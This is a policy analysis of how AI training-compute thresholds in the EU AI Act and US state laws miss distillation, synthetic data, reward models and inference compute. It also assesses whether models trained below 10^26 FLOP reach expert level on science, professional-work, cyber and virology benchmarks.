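
Some of the gains that researchers credit to better algorithms came from compute used on a different model or after training ended. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind wrote that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute when lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, so counting only pre-training missed little. They argue that the usual counts now miss the ability that comes from distillation, synthetic data, reward models and the computation a finished model uses while answering.

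### Distillation

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns to give a high probability to the token that comes next in a text. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) assigns a probability to every possible next token, and another model (the student) learns to match those probabilities. They carry more information than the correct token alone because they also show which other tokens were plausible. Developers who can't see a teacher's probabilities can train the student on text the teacher wrote.

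The compute goes into training the teacher, running it to produce the student's targets, and training the student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, put all of this into one formula. With the rough rule that a forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, it becomes:

Total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + a × 2 × N_T × D_S + b × 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's parameter counts, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The factors a and b, each from 0 to 1, are the fractions of the compute for running the teacher (a) and training it (b) that are included in the total. When both are 0, the formula is the usual 6 × N × D for the student alone.

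California's SB 53 appears to set both a and b to 0, as do the matching New York and Illinois laws. SB 53 counts compute from later work only if the developer applies that work to "a preceding foundation model" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). A student is usually a separate model, not a modified version of its teacher, so a plain reading leaves out the teacher's compute. The EU sets b to 0, since the European Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's training. It probably sets a to 1, since the guidelines generally count whatever contributes to a model's capabilities, which should include running the teacher.

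Reported compute savings from distillation vary a lot. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. Anyone who didn't already have BERT would also have needed the compute to train it.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines newer cases, including DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose written solutions DeepSeek used to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, against 71.5 percent for R1, and 94.3 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 97.3 percent. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 33.8 percent on GPQA Diamond but still reached 83.9 percent on MATH. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by orders of magnitude.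 These savings differ too much for either to represent capability in general. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold, probably less than tenfold, but describes the evidence as patchy.

The transfer itself takes very little compute. R1's solutions came to about 4 billion tokens, and R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so generating the solutions took roughly 3 × 10^20 operations, not counting rejected drafts. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24, more than ten thousand times as much. In a case like this, a rule that counts the compute for running the teacher but not for training it leaves out almost all of the compute behind what the student inherited.

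But the teacher's training compute is a poor guide to how much capability the student gains from it. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, observes that the best teacher is often a smaller model than expected. Busbridge and colleagues found in controlled tests that, past a certain point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student because the student can no longer imitate it well. Lambert also argues that distillation from outside models matters less than it used to, because open models now get more of their final performance from reinforcement learning.

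### Synthetic data

A developer can also use one model to generate training material for another, such as textbook passages or worked solutions. If the generating model has more than three times as many parameters as the model being trained, generating each token takes more compute than training on it once. Drafts that the developer discards add to the compute used.

Microsoft's phi-4 is an extreme case, because so much of its training data was synthetic. Epoch AI estimates that generating that data with GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, took about 25 percent as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Even that is smaller than the 30 percent error the Commission allows in a developer's estimate. The large omission is again the compute used to train the stronger model, GPT-4o.

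SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, and a plain reading of "training run" would not include the compute used to generate it. The EU does count that compute, except when the data is publicly accessible. The Commission makes this exception because AI-generated text on the open web may be indistinguishable from other text. The EU rule will also be hard to apply when another company's closed model generated the data, since the developer training on the data won't know how many parameters that model has.

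The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, which helps a little here. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) sets out criteria for grading these summaries. Providers are asked to name any model on the market that generated synthetic data in one field, and to give information about models that are not on the market in another. A regulator could use these fields to identify a teacher model, but they cover its identity and training data, not its compute.

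Nobody has cleanly measured the gain from synthetic data alone. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the contribution of teacher-written data, because that data was only one part of the training method. Some uses of AI in preparing data are hard to capture in a count of operations. For Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot had models generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading rules.

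### Reward models

In reinforcement learning, something has to score the model's attempts. A program can check a numerical answer or run a piece of code. For work that is harder to check, developers often train a second model, a reward model, to predict how good a response is. They may generate millions of responses to train the reward model, then run it on each new attempt while the main model learns.

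The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models. They don't specify whether to count the compute used to run a reward model during reinforcement learning, but the general rule suggests that it should count, because the reward model's scores shape what the main model learns. SB 53 includes "reinforcement learning" in its total but doesn't specify whether that covers running the reward model.

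There is little evidence of benefit. Epoch AI cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where OpenAI's system performed at gold-medal level and its researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier". This is the developer's own explanation, and without a comparison run or a compute figure, it can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain.

### Longer reasoning

Developers of reasoning models use compute for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length, and users then use more compute each time the model does so. Both the American and the European rules count the training compute. The law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that this reinforcement learning could push a model over 10^26 FLOP even if its pre-training stayed below that threshold.

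Neither count includes the compute a model uses to produce answers. SB 53 covers the compute a model "was trained using", and the AI Act's recital on cumulative compute refers to activities "prior to deployment". Before the Commission issued its guidelines, Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the Act's wording would have to stretch "quite far" to capture what makes reasoning models capable.

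The gains are among the largest recorded for any practice of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond and 50 percent on the hardest MATH problems. Its reasoning model o1, at a high effort setting, scored 77 and 95 percent. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was built on GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. It thinks using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Because o1 had both additional training and longer answers, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

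Because of results like these, a score means little unless we know how much computation the model used to get it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a curve against inference compute instead of a single number, since a test that fixes the amount of compute can miss improvements in how newer models use more of it. If the curve flattens, the model may have reached its ceiling, or the testers may have let it use the extra compute badly. Scores also depend on tools. With the same training, OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them.

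### One student, several totals

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a student model on the outputs of a teacher that took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. The student has 50 billion parameters and trains on 16.7 trillion tokens, and the teacher has 1 trillion parameters and supplies a target for each token. At two operations per parameter per token, running the teacher takes 2 × 10^12 × 16.7 × 10^12, or about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, more than six times as many as training the student.

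| What the total includes | Operations | Against the legal lines |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 5 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 and 10^26 |
| The above, plus running the teacher | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above 10^25, below 10^26 |
| The above, plus a tenth of the teacher's training, if ten students share it | 8.8 × 10^25 | Above 10^25, below 10^26 |
| The above, but with all of the teacher's training | 5.4 × 10^26 | Above both |

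The total varies by a factor of more than a hundred across the rows, even though the student model is the same in each. On the readings above, the American states would count 5 × 10^24 operations. The EU would probably count 3.8 × 10^25, enough to trigger its presumption of systemic risk. If the teacher had generated only 100 billion tokens of the training text, running it would have added 2 × 10^23 operations, and the student would have stayed below the EU threshold too.

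No current rule uses the sum in the last row. The distillation clause in New York's original bill would have covered this student model without requiring that calculation. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the clause as applying to the use of a larger model "or the output therefrom" to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

The table also leaves out the computation used to run the models. The student uses about 10^11 operations per token, so if it generates 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime, that adds 10^25 operations, twice what its training took. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about twenty times the computation of a 500-token answer, but the training count is the same for both.

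### Spending less and spending elsewhere

True efficiency lowers the total computation needed to obtain a capability. A better network design can do this without increasing the computation used by any other model. Distillation, synthetic data and reward models shift part of the computation to another model, while long reasoning shifts it from training to when the model is used. The first row of the table shows how much computation the student's developer used, and the last shows how much a developer without a teacher model would need to follow the same route.

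Busbridge and colleagues provide the best evidence that distillation moves training compute to the teacher instead of reducing the total. They trained students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Whenever the budget included the teacher's training, the best student did worse than a model of the same size trained directly with the same total compute. Distillation did better only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute. Their experiments measured pre-training loss in fairly small models, so they don't establish whether the same is true of teachers that gained their skill through reinforcement learning.

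When enough students share a teacher, distillation reduces total compute across all developers as well as the compute each student's developer needs. Suppose that training directly to the student's level would take five times as much compute as training the student, or 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which fits Epoch AI's several-fold guess. If the teacher writes 100 billion tokens for each student, distillation lowers the total once about 26 students have shared the teacher's training. Fewer students are needed if the teacher is also a product, since its owner would have trained it anyway.

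A student model can also learn more efficiently when its teacher gives more detailed feedback. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for the whole attempt. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports that Alibaba's Qwen team used this method to raise a model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, from 55.0 to 74.4 percent with 1,800 chip-hours. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and reached 67.6 percent.

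In its own experiment, Thinking Machines compared on-policy distillation with further training on teacher-written solutions. Distillation used 9× less compute if the solutions already existed, and about 30× less if the total included the compute for writing them. Including that compute favors distillation because the alternative uses the teacher even more. However, the baseline is an extrapolation, and neither figure includes training the teacher.

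The teacher also doesn't have to be larger than the student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that many leading developers now train several specialists from one base model, each with reinforcement learning in a single field, and then distill them into one student of the same size. For GLM-5, the teacher was an earlier version of the same model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. Each prompt goes to only one specialist, so adding specialists increases the compute needed to train the teachers but not the compute needed to run them. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that its student, trained this way, matched or beat the strongest teacher in most fields.

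The European rule treats these specialists inconsistently. The guidelines exclude their training if a developer distills them into a student, but include it if the developer averages their weights into a single model. *P²-MOPD* (2026) combines the two methods by training a student together with a weighted mixture of the specialists' parameters. The guidelines would presumably count the specialists' training in that case, even though the specialists play much the same role as in ordinary distillation.

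Tracing the compute further back has no natural stopping point either. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes a cycle in which developers distill what one model learned in post-training into the pre-training of the next. A teacher model may therefore have had earlier teachers, and adding the compute of all of them to each new model's total would count the same training runs many times.

Developing better algorithms also takes compute. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, which the EU count generally leaves out. A method that cuts a training run from 10^26 operations to 10^25 could have taken more than 10^26 to discover. It would still save compute overall if enough later models used it, as would a teacher model if enough student models were trained from it.

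## What "expert level" means, and which models below 10^26 have reached it

The American states count only the operations used to train the model itself. By that count, several models far below 10^26 have outscored human specialists on tests in the specialists' own fields. But people use "expert level" to mean at least three different achievements, and a model can reach one without being close to the next.

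Expert level is easiest to check with a written test. A model reaches expert level in this sense if it answers more questions correctly than people trained in the subject. The usual example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

A stricter meaning concerns work products, such as a legal memo, a financial model or working software. OpenAI's GDPval sets tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's output with a human professional's, without knowing which is which.

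In the strictest sense, a model is at expert level if it could replace an expert across a whole job. For a security researcher, no standard test covers all of the work, which includes deciding which systems are worth examining, getting information that nobody wrote down, noticing when an approach is failing, and keeping this up for months.

The state laws refer to "expert-level assistance" with weapons, which doesn't quite match any of the three. A model could give that kind of help without being able to do the expert's whole job. It could also do very well in an exam but be useless to a novice whose experiment has failed. Tests built around practical problems probably come closest to what the lawmakers had in mind.

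### How researchers measure the experts

Researchers get an expert score by giving qualified people the same questions as the model under set conditions. For GPQA, David Rein and colleagues hired people who had or were working toward doctorates in the relevant field, and they answered 65 percent of the questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields scored 34 percent, even with full web access and an average of more than half an hour per question.

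GPQA Diamond is roughly the subset of questions that the experts got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. The experts scored about 81 percent on it, but that overstates what experts know, because the questions were selected partly on whether these same experts answered them correctly. OpenAI later gave the Diamond questions to a new group of people with doctorates, who scored 69.7 percent. These two reasonable baselines differ by about eleven points, so some models count as expert level under one but not the other.

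Experts also have good reason to guess and move on if they face a short time limit or earn a flat fee per question. Rein and colleagues paid bonuses for correct answers to counter this. Developers usually report their own models' results under generous conditions. The model card for Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, reports every result at the highest reasoning effort.

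Contamination also favors the models. The GPQA questions have been public since 2023, and if some of them are in a model's training data, the test partly measures memory. Human experts seeing the questions for the first time don't have this advantage. A score just above the expert baseline is therefore weak evidence of expert-level ability, though a 20-point lead is harder to attribute to contamination.

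In cybersecurity, "expert" often describes the task, and there may be no human score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its short cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an expert task calls for ten or more years of experience. Only 8 of the 70 tasks were at that level, and each model had five attempts at every task. AISI also uses simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete one of them. The estimate gives a sense of scale, but it isn't the same as timing a group of experts.

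### How much compute the open models used

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the best cases because their developers usually publish enough information to estimate training compute with the 6 × N × D formula. Companies that keep their weights private rarely publish that information.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is an early example. Epoch AI estimated that its training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, mostly for the base model, DeepSeek-V3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts the cost of training the base model at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, that would buy about 8 × 10^24 operations, which suggests a run of similar size.

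The next generation was not much larger. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Moonshot model with 32 billion active parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10^24 operations. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor that continued training from K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, which brings the total to about 5.9 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek trained both models in its V4 series on more than 32 trillion tokens. Pre-training took at least 2.5 × 10^24 operations for V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, and at least 9.4 × 10^24 for V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. V4-Pro's compute is very close to the European threshold of 10^25, and about 6 percent more, from either another 2 trillion tokens or post-training, would have taken it across. It is still less than a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26.

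Kimi K3's training compute is harder to estimate because the model card doesn't give the number of training tokens. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, so pre-training would reach 10^26 FLOP at about 160 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4, the total would be 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. At K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters, it would be 3.1 × 10^25, and at K2.5's higher ratio, 6.2 × 10^25. A reasonable range is therefore 2 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European line and below the American one.

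Post-training could in principle have brought K3's total to 10^26 FLOP, since Moonshot put a lot of work into reinforcement learning. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, gives a number that allows a rough check. It says the company created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can practice using tools) for all of K3's training and evaluation. If pre-training took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the top of the range, reinforcement learning would have had to add 4 × 10^25. At eight operations per active parameter per token, two to write the token and six to learn from it, that is 48 trillion tokens, or more than 900,000 per sandbox. K3 can hold only about a million tokens at once, so the average session would have had to nearly fill its memory. Some of the training won't have used sandboxes, so this check isn't conclusive, but K3 is very probably below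 10^26.

The table sets these estimates beside the test results. It also includes OpenAI's o3, a closed model, because of its score in virology.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Test | Model's result | Experts' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 (Epoch AI's estimate) | GPQA Diamond, science questions | 71.5% | 69.7% or about 81%, depending on the group |
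| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | At least 9.4 × 10^24, from published size and data; post-training not included | GPQA Diamond | 90.1% | Same |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2 to 6 × 10^25, from published size and an assumed token count | GPQA Diamond | 93.5% | Same |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Same | GDPval-AA v2, professional work products | Rating of 1686 | No rating given |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Same | ExploitBench, turning software flaws into attacks | 32% | No score given |
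| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Same | The Last Ones, attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 of 32 on average; finished 1 run in 10 | Estimated 20 hours to finish |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Same | Moonshot's own exploit tasks | 14 of 36 | All solvable, in an estimated 540 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | K3's total plus an unknown amount of post-training | Three newer AISI cyber ranges | Comparable to Claude Mythos 5 | No score given |
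| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | Undisclosed; probably below 10^26 | Virology Capabilities Test, laboratory problems | 43.8% | 22.1% |

### Science questions

DeepSeek-R1 scored less than two points above OpenAI's group of experts on GPQA Diamond and well below the original group. Anyone who called it expert level in early 2025 was relying on the lower of these two expert scores, and a little contamination of its training data with test questions could have produced the whole lead.

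The evidence is much stronger for the 2026 models. V4-Pro's 90.1 percent is about nine points above even the inflated baseline. *DeepSeek V4*, which reproduces a comparison from DeepSeek's technical report, lists 90.5 percent for Kimi K2.6, a later model in the K2 line. If K2.6 used the same pre-training as K2.5, Moonshot reached that score with roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, less than twice the compute used for R1. Better post-training probably explains much of the improvement, and learning from the outputs of stronger models may explain some.

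DeepSeek has since lowered the requirement further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the base version of a newer, smaller model performs on par with V4-Pro's base while using far fewer active parameters. The smaller model also predicted held-out text better than V4-Pro in every category tested. These are DeepSeek's internal tests, although it ran all its models under the same settings.

GPQA Diamond now does little to show which of the leading models is best. K3 and GPT-5.5 both scored 93.5 percent, about two questions better than the 92.6 percent of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The gaps are larger on harder tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from specialists in many fields, K3 scored 43.5 percent without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K3 scored 23.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3. According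 to Neurohive, Moonshot names research-level reasoning as the main thing to improve.

So K3 answers multiple-choice questions on textbook science better than most scientists, but still fails most problems of the kind a physicist might meet in research. Both tests are written exams in "expert" material, so a law that relied on one of them would need to specify which.

### Professional work

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. It rates models using chess's Elo system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. K3 was rated 1686 when it came out, compared with 1747 for Fable 5, 1736 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1593 for Claude Opus 4.8. By the standard Elo formula, K3 should win about 41 percent of comparisons with Fable 5 and 63 percent of those with Opus 4.8.

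Moonshot AI gives no rating for human professionals, so we can compare K3 with them only indirectly, through OpenAI's models. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9 percent of comparisons on the original GDPval. K3's rating on the Artificial Analysis version is 195 points above that of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model. If GPT-5.5 is at least as good as GPT-5.2 at this work, K3 should match or beat professionals on most of these tasks.

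That is decent evidence, but it depends on results from two versions of the test and on several assumptions. GDPval also judges the finished document from a well-specified task, whereas a professional often has to find out what the client wants. And one serious error in a contract can matter more than ten well-written clauses.

Within a single profession, the same model can also look excellent or poor depending on the test. K3 met 94.6 percent of the grading criteria on Harvey Lab-AA, a test of legal work, the best score in Moonshot's table. On Legal Research Bench, it scored 44.2 percent, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

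Some of the enthusiasm for K3 came from comparisons with other models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which produces what users see on a web page. Blind tests help remove the effect of brand loyalty, but beating other models doesn't show that K3 matches a professional web developer.

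The LessWrong post *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* is more skeptical, arguing that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use and that, after correcting for this, it is about as capable as one would expect from its size. That seems plausible because developers tune their models to popular benchmarks, but the size of the correction is a matter of judgment.

There is much less evidence about whole jobs. Neurohive describes a 48-hour run in which K3 designed and checked a prototype chip without human help, which it says would normally take a team of engineers months. K3 also reproduced a known astrophysics result in about two hours, compared with one to two weeks for an experienced researcher. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the work of speeding up Moonshot's low-level chip code.

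The last example is the most interesting because Moonshot needed the work done and would have noticed if it was bad. But all three projects had clear goals and automatic ways to check progress, and Moonshot chose which ones to publicize. The chip worked in simulation, but nobody has reported manufacturing it. K3 scored 41.0 percent on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The best score in Moonshot's table was Fable 5's 43.3 percent, so models on both sides of the compute line still failed more than half of that test.

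### Cybersecurity

Cyber tests are more relevant to the laws than legal memos are, and K3 at first looked much weaker on them. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it jointly with AISI in July 2026. On ExploitBench, K3 had to build working attacks from known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

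The gap was widest at the most dangerous step, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 never achieved it in 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average. In The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that AISI thinks would take an expert 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. The simulation has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built into the network, so completing it is much easier than breaking into a well-run company. Still, a person who could complete the simulated attack even one time in ten would have real skill.

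Moonshot's own tests give a similar impression. Neurohive reports that K3 solved 14 of 36 tasks that required a complete working attack. Humans can solve all of them, in an estimated average of 15 hours each. K3 also found 16 previously unknown flaws in six widely used software projects. Security experts confirmed two of its findings in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Finding new flaws in software that many people have already examined is expert work by any ordinary standard, even if K3 can't do everything that a good security researcher does.

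DeepSeek V4-Pro used less compute and was weaker. On AISI's short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. AISI hasn't published V4-Pro's score on the expert tasks alone. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives pass rates on those tasks of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 for Claude Mythos Preview and 48.6 for Opus 4.7. V4-Pro probably failed more than half of the expert tasks, since it only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the short ones.

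V4-Pro was also much cheaper to run than Opus 4.5. AISI estimates that an attempt at The Last Ones cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5. Someone could therefore make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

The July results for K3 were out of date by the end of the year. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes as a post-trained version of K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defenses. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest range.

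The new ranges differ from the July tests, so the results don't show exactly how much K3.1 Pro improved on K3. But it improved without a new pre-training run, and its weights are available to anyone. K3.1 Pro is also probably below 10^26. If K3's pre-training took no more than 6 × 10^25 operations, post-training for both models would have had to add at least 4 × 10^25 to put K3.1 Pro over the threshold. K3.1 Pro's results are the strongest evidence so far that a model under the American threshold can have serious offensive cyber ability.

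### Virology

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment went wrong. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

This baseline is better than most because the experts answered questions in their own specialties, and the questions cover knowledge that people usually pick up in the lab. But the test is written, so it can't show whether a novice with o3's help could carry out the work, which also takes manual skill, equipment and patience.

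OpenAI hasn't disclosed o3's training compute, which is the larger difficulty. If the company built o3 on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI thinks it did with o1, the total was probably below 10^26, but outsiders can't confirm that. The open-weight models' compute is fairly clear, but none of the 45 benchmarks in Moonshot's results for K3 is in virology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests, so K3.1 Pro's success on them can't replace a biology result.

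### How far ahead the largest models are

Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into the strongest closed models of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published figures for Fable 5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. As of July 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI could estimate was for xAI's Grok 4, by then a year old, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest training runs of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 40 to 125 times as much as K3. It may not have continued, because companies may have put the money into reinforcement learning, experiments or serving customers instead.

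K3 was not far behind overall, scoring 57 at release on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's average of benchmark scores, compared with 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on the same index in October.

K3's result is less dramatic on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the regularly updated version of the common scale that Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers built. According to the LessWrong post on K3, the model's preliminary, unofficial score fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so its release didn't mark a sudden leap.

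Neither index is much use for judging a specific danger. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture a model's abilities, and found that some companies' models did better at coding, or at visual tasks, than their overall capability would predict. K3 is an extreme example, because in July 2026 it was within three points of the leaders on the Intelligence Index but 44 points behind them at building exploits.

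In mid-2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The December results suggest that the gap has broadly held, because K3.1 Pro came out about four months after Mythos 5. Both open and closed models have improved a great deal in the meantime, so much more dangerous abilities are now available to anyone, even with a steady gap.

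### Which claims hold below 10^26

Models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP have reached expert level on written science tests. DeepSeek-R1 arguably did so in January 2025, and V4-Pro clearly did fifteen months later. V4-Pro's pre-training used about a tenth of the compute threshold in the American laws, so post-training would have had to use more than nine times as much compute as pre-training to put it over the line, and nothing suggests that it did. The virology result is probably another example, but only OpenAI knows how much compute went into training that model.

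Models below 10^26 FLOP have probably reached expert level on professional work products, but this is disputed. An earlier model already matched professionals on most GDPval tasks, and K3 rates above models that came after that one, but nobody has published a direct comparison between K3 and professionals. In cybersecurity, K3 has found new flaws in important software, and K3.1 Pro performs like a leading closed model from mid-2026. Both can do some of an expert's work. A fair test of whether they match experts in general would need human scores on the same tasks, but the published results mostly give estimates of how long a human would take.

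There is no evidence that a model below 10^26 FLOP can replace an expert across a whole job. The published cases are single projects lasting hours or days, and the models' developers reported most of them. This should not reassure regulators much, because someone planning an attack may need a model's help with only one difficult part of it.

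## When a capability falls below a fixed threshold

A few lines of algebra turn a rate of algorithmic progress into a date. Suppose a model first shows some capability after a training run of C0 operations, and the compute needed for that capability then falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, the requirement is:

C(t) = C0 / r^t

A developer can reach the capability while staying under a threshold T once C(t) has fallen to T. Solving for t gives:

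t = log(C0 / T) / log(r)

If the capability first appears at 10^27 operations and the threshold is 10^26, the compute required has to fall tenfold. That takes 2.1 years at r = 3, one year at r = 10 and under seven months at r = 60. The table adds other starting points and a column for r = 20, the top of the working range of 3× to 20× a year. The last column is an extreme case.

| Compute at which the capability first appears | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 60 |
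|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4's estimated total) | 1.5 years | 8 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 10^27 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 9 months | 7 months |
| 5 × 10^27 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 11 months |
| 10^28 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

The formula uses the logarithm of C0, so errors in C0 have a fairly small effect. Doubling C0 adds about eight months at r = 3 and less than four months at r = 10. The choice of r matters more, especially at the low end of the range.

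A bigger problem is that C0 in the formula is the least compute that could have produced the capability on the day it appeared, but outsiders know only how much the first developer used. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 within about a month on roughly a fifth of the compute, but at r = 10 the formula would have predicted eight months.

Kimi K3.1 Pro raises the same difficulty, since it matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three newer cyber ranges only about four months after that model's release. If we guess that Mythos 5 took 10^27 operations to train and that K3.1 Pro stayed below 10^26, the compute required fell tenfold in a third of a year. That would mean r = 1,000, which is far too fast to be algorithmic progress alone. Anthropic probably finished training some time before the release, three test networks cover only a small part of what either model can do, and a developer that is behind can sometimes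 train on a leading model's outputs. The times in the table therefore suit broad capability better than a single skill, and some individual skills will be achievable below the threshold much sooner.

### Lowering the line to match capability, or raising it to match the largest runs

Inverting the formula gives how far a threshold would have to fall to stay at the same capability. About 3.1 years separate the executive order of October 2023 from December 2026. At r = 3, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of 3^3.1, or about 30, in that time. A capability that required 10^26 operations in October 2023 would now require about 3.3 × 10^24, almost exactly the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, a run of that size costs about $2.3 million.

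Nobody had trained a 10^26 model in October 2023, so the capability of such a model is itself an extrapolation from smaller ones. The higher rates give results that are hard to believe. At r = 10, the corrected line would be 8 × 10^22 operations, which costs about $56,000. At r = 20, it would be 9 × 10^21, which a single A100 chip could perform in eleven months at full speed. At r = 60, the same chip would need eleven days. If one old chip could reproduce the best that 2023's methods could do with $70 million of computing, many people would have noticed. The high catch-up rates can't have held for three years across a broad range of abilities, though they may well describe particular benchmarks over a year or so. A rate close to 3× is safer for corrections that span several years.

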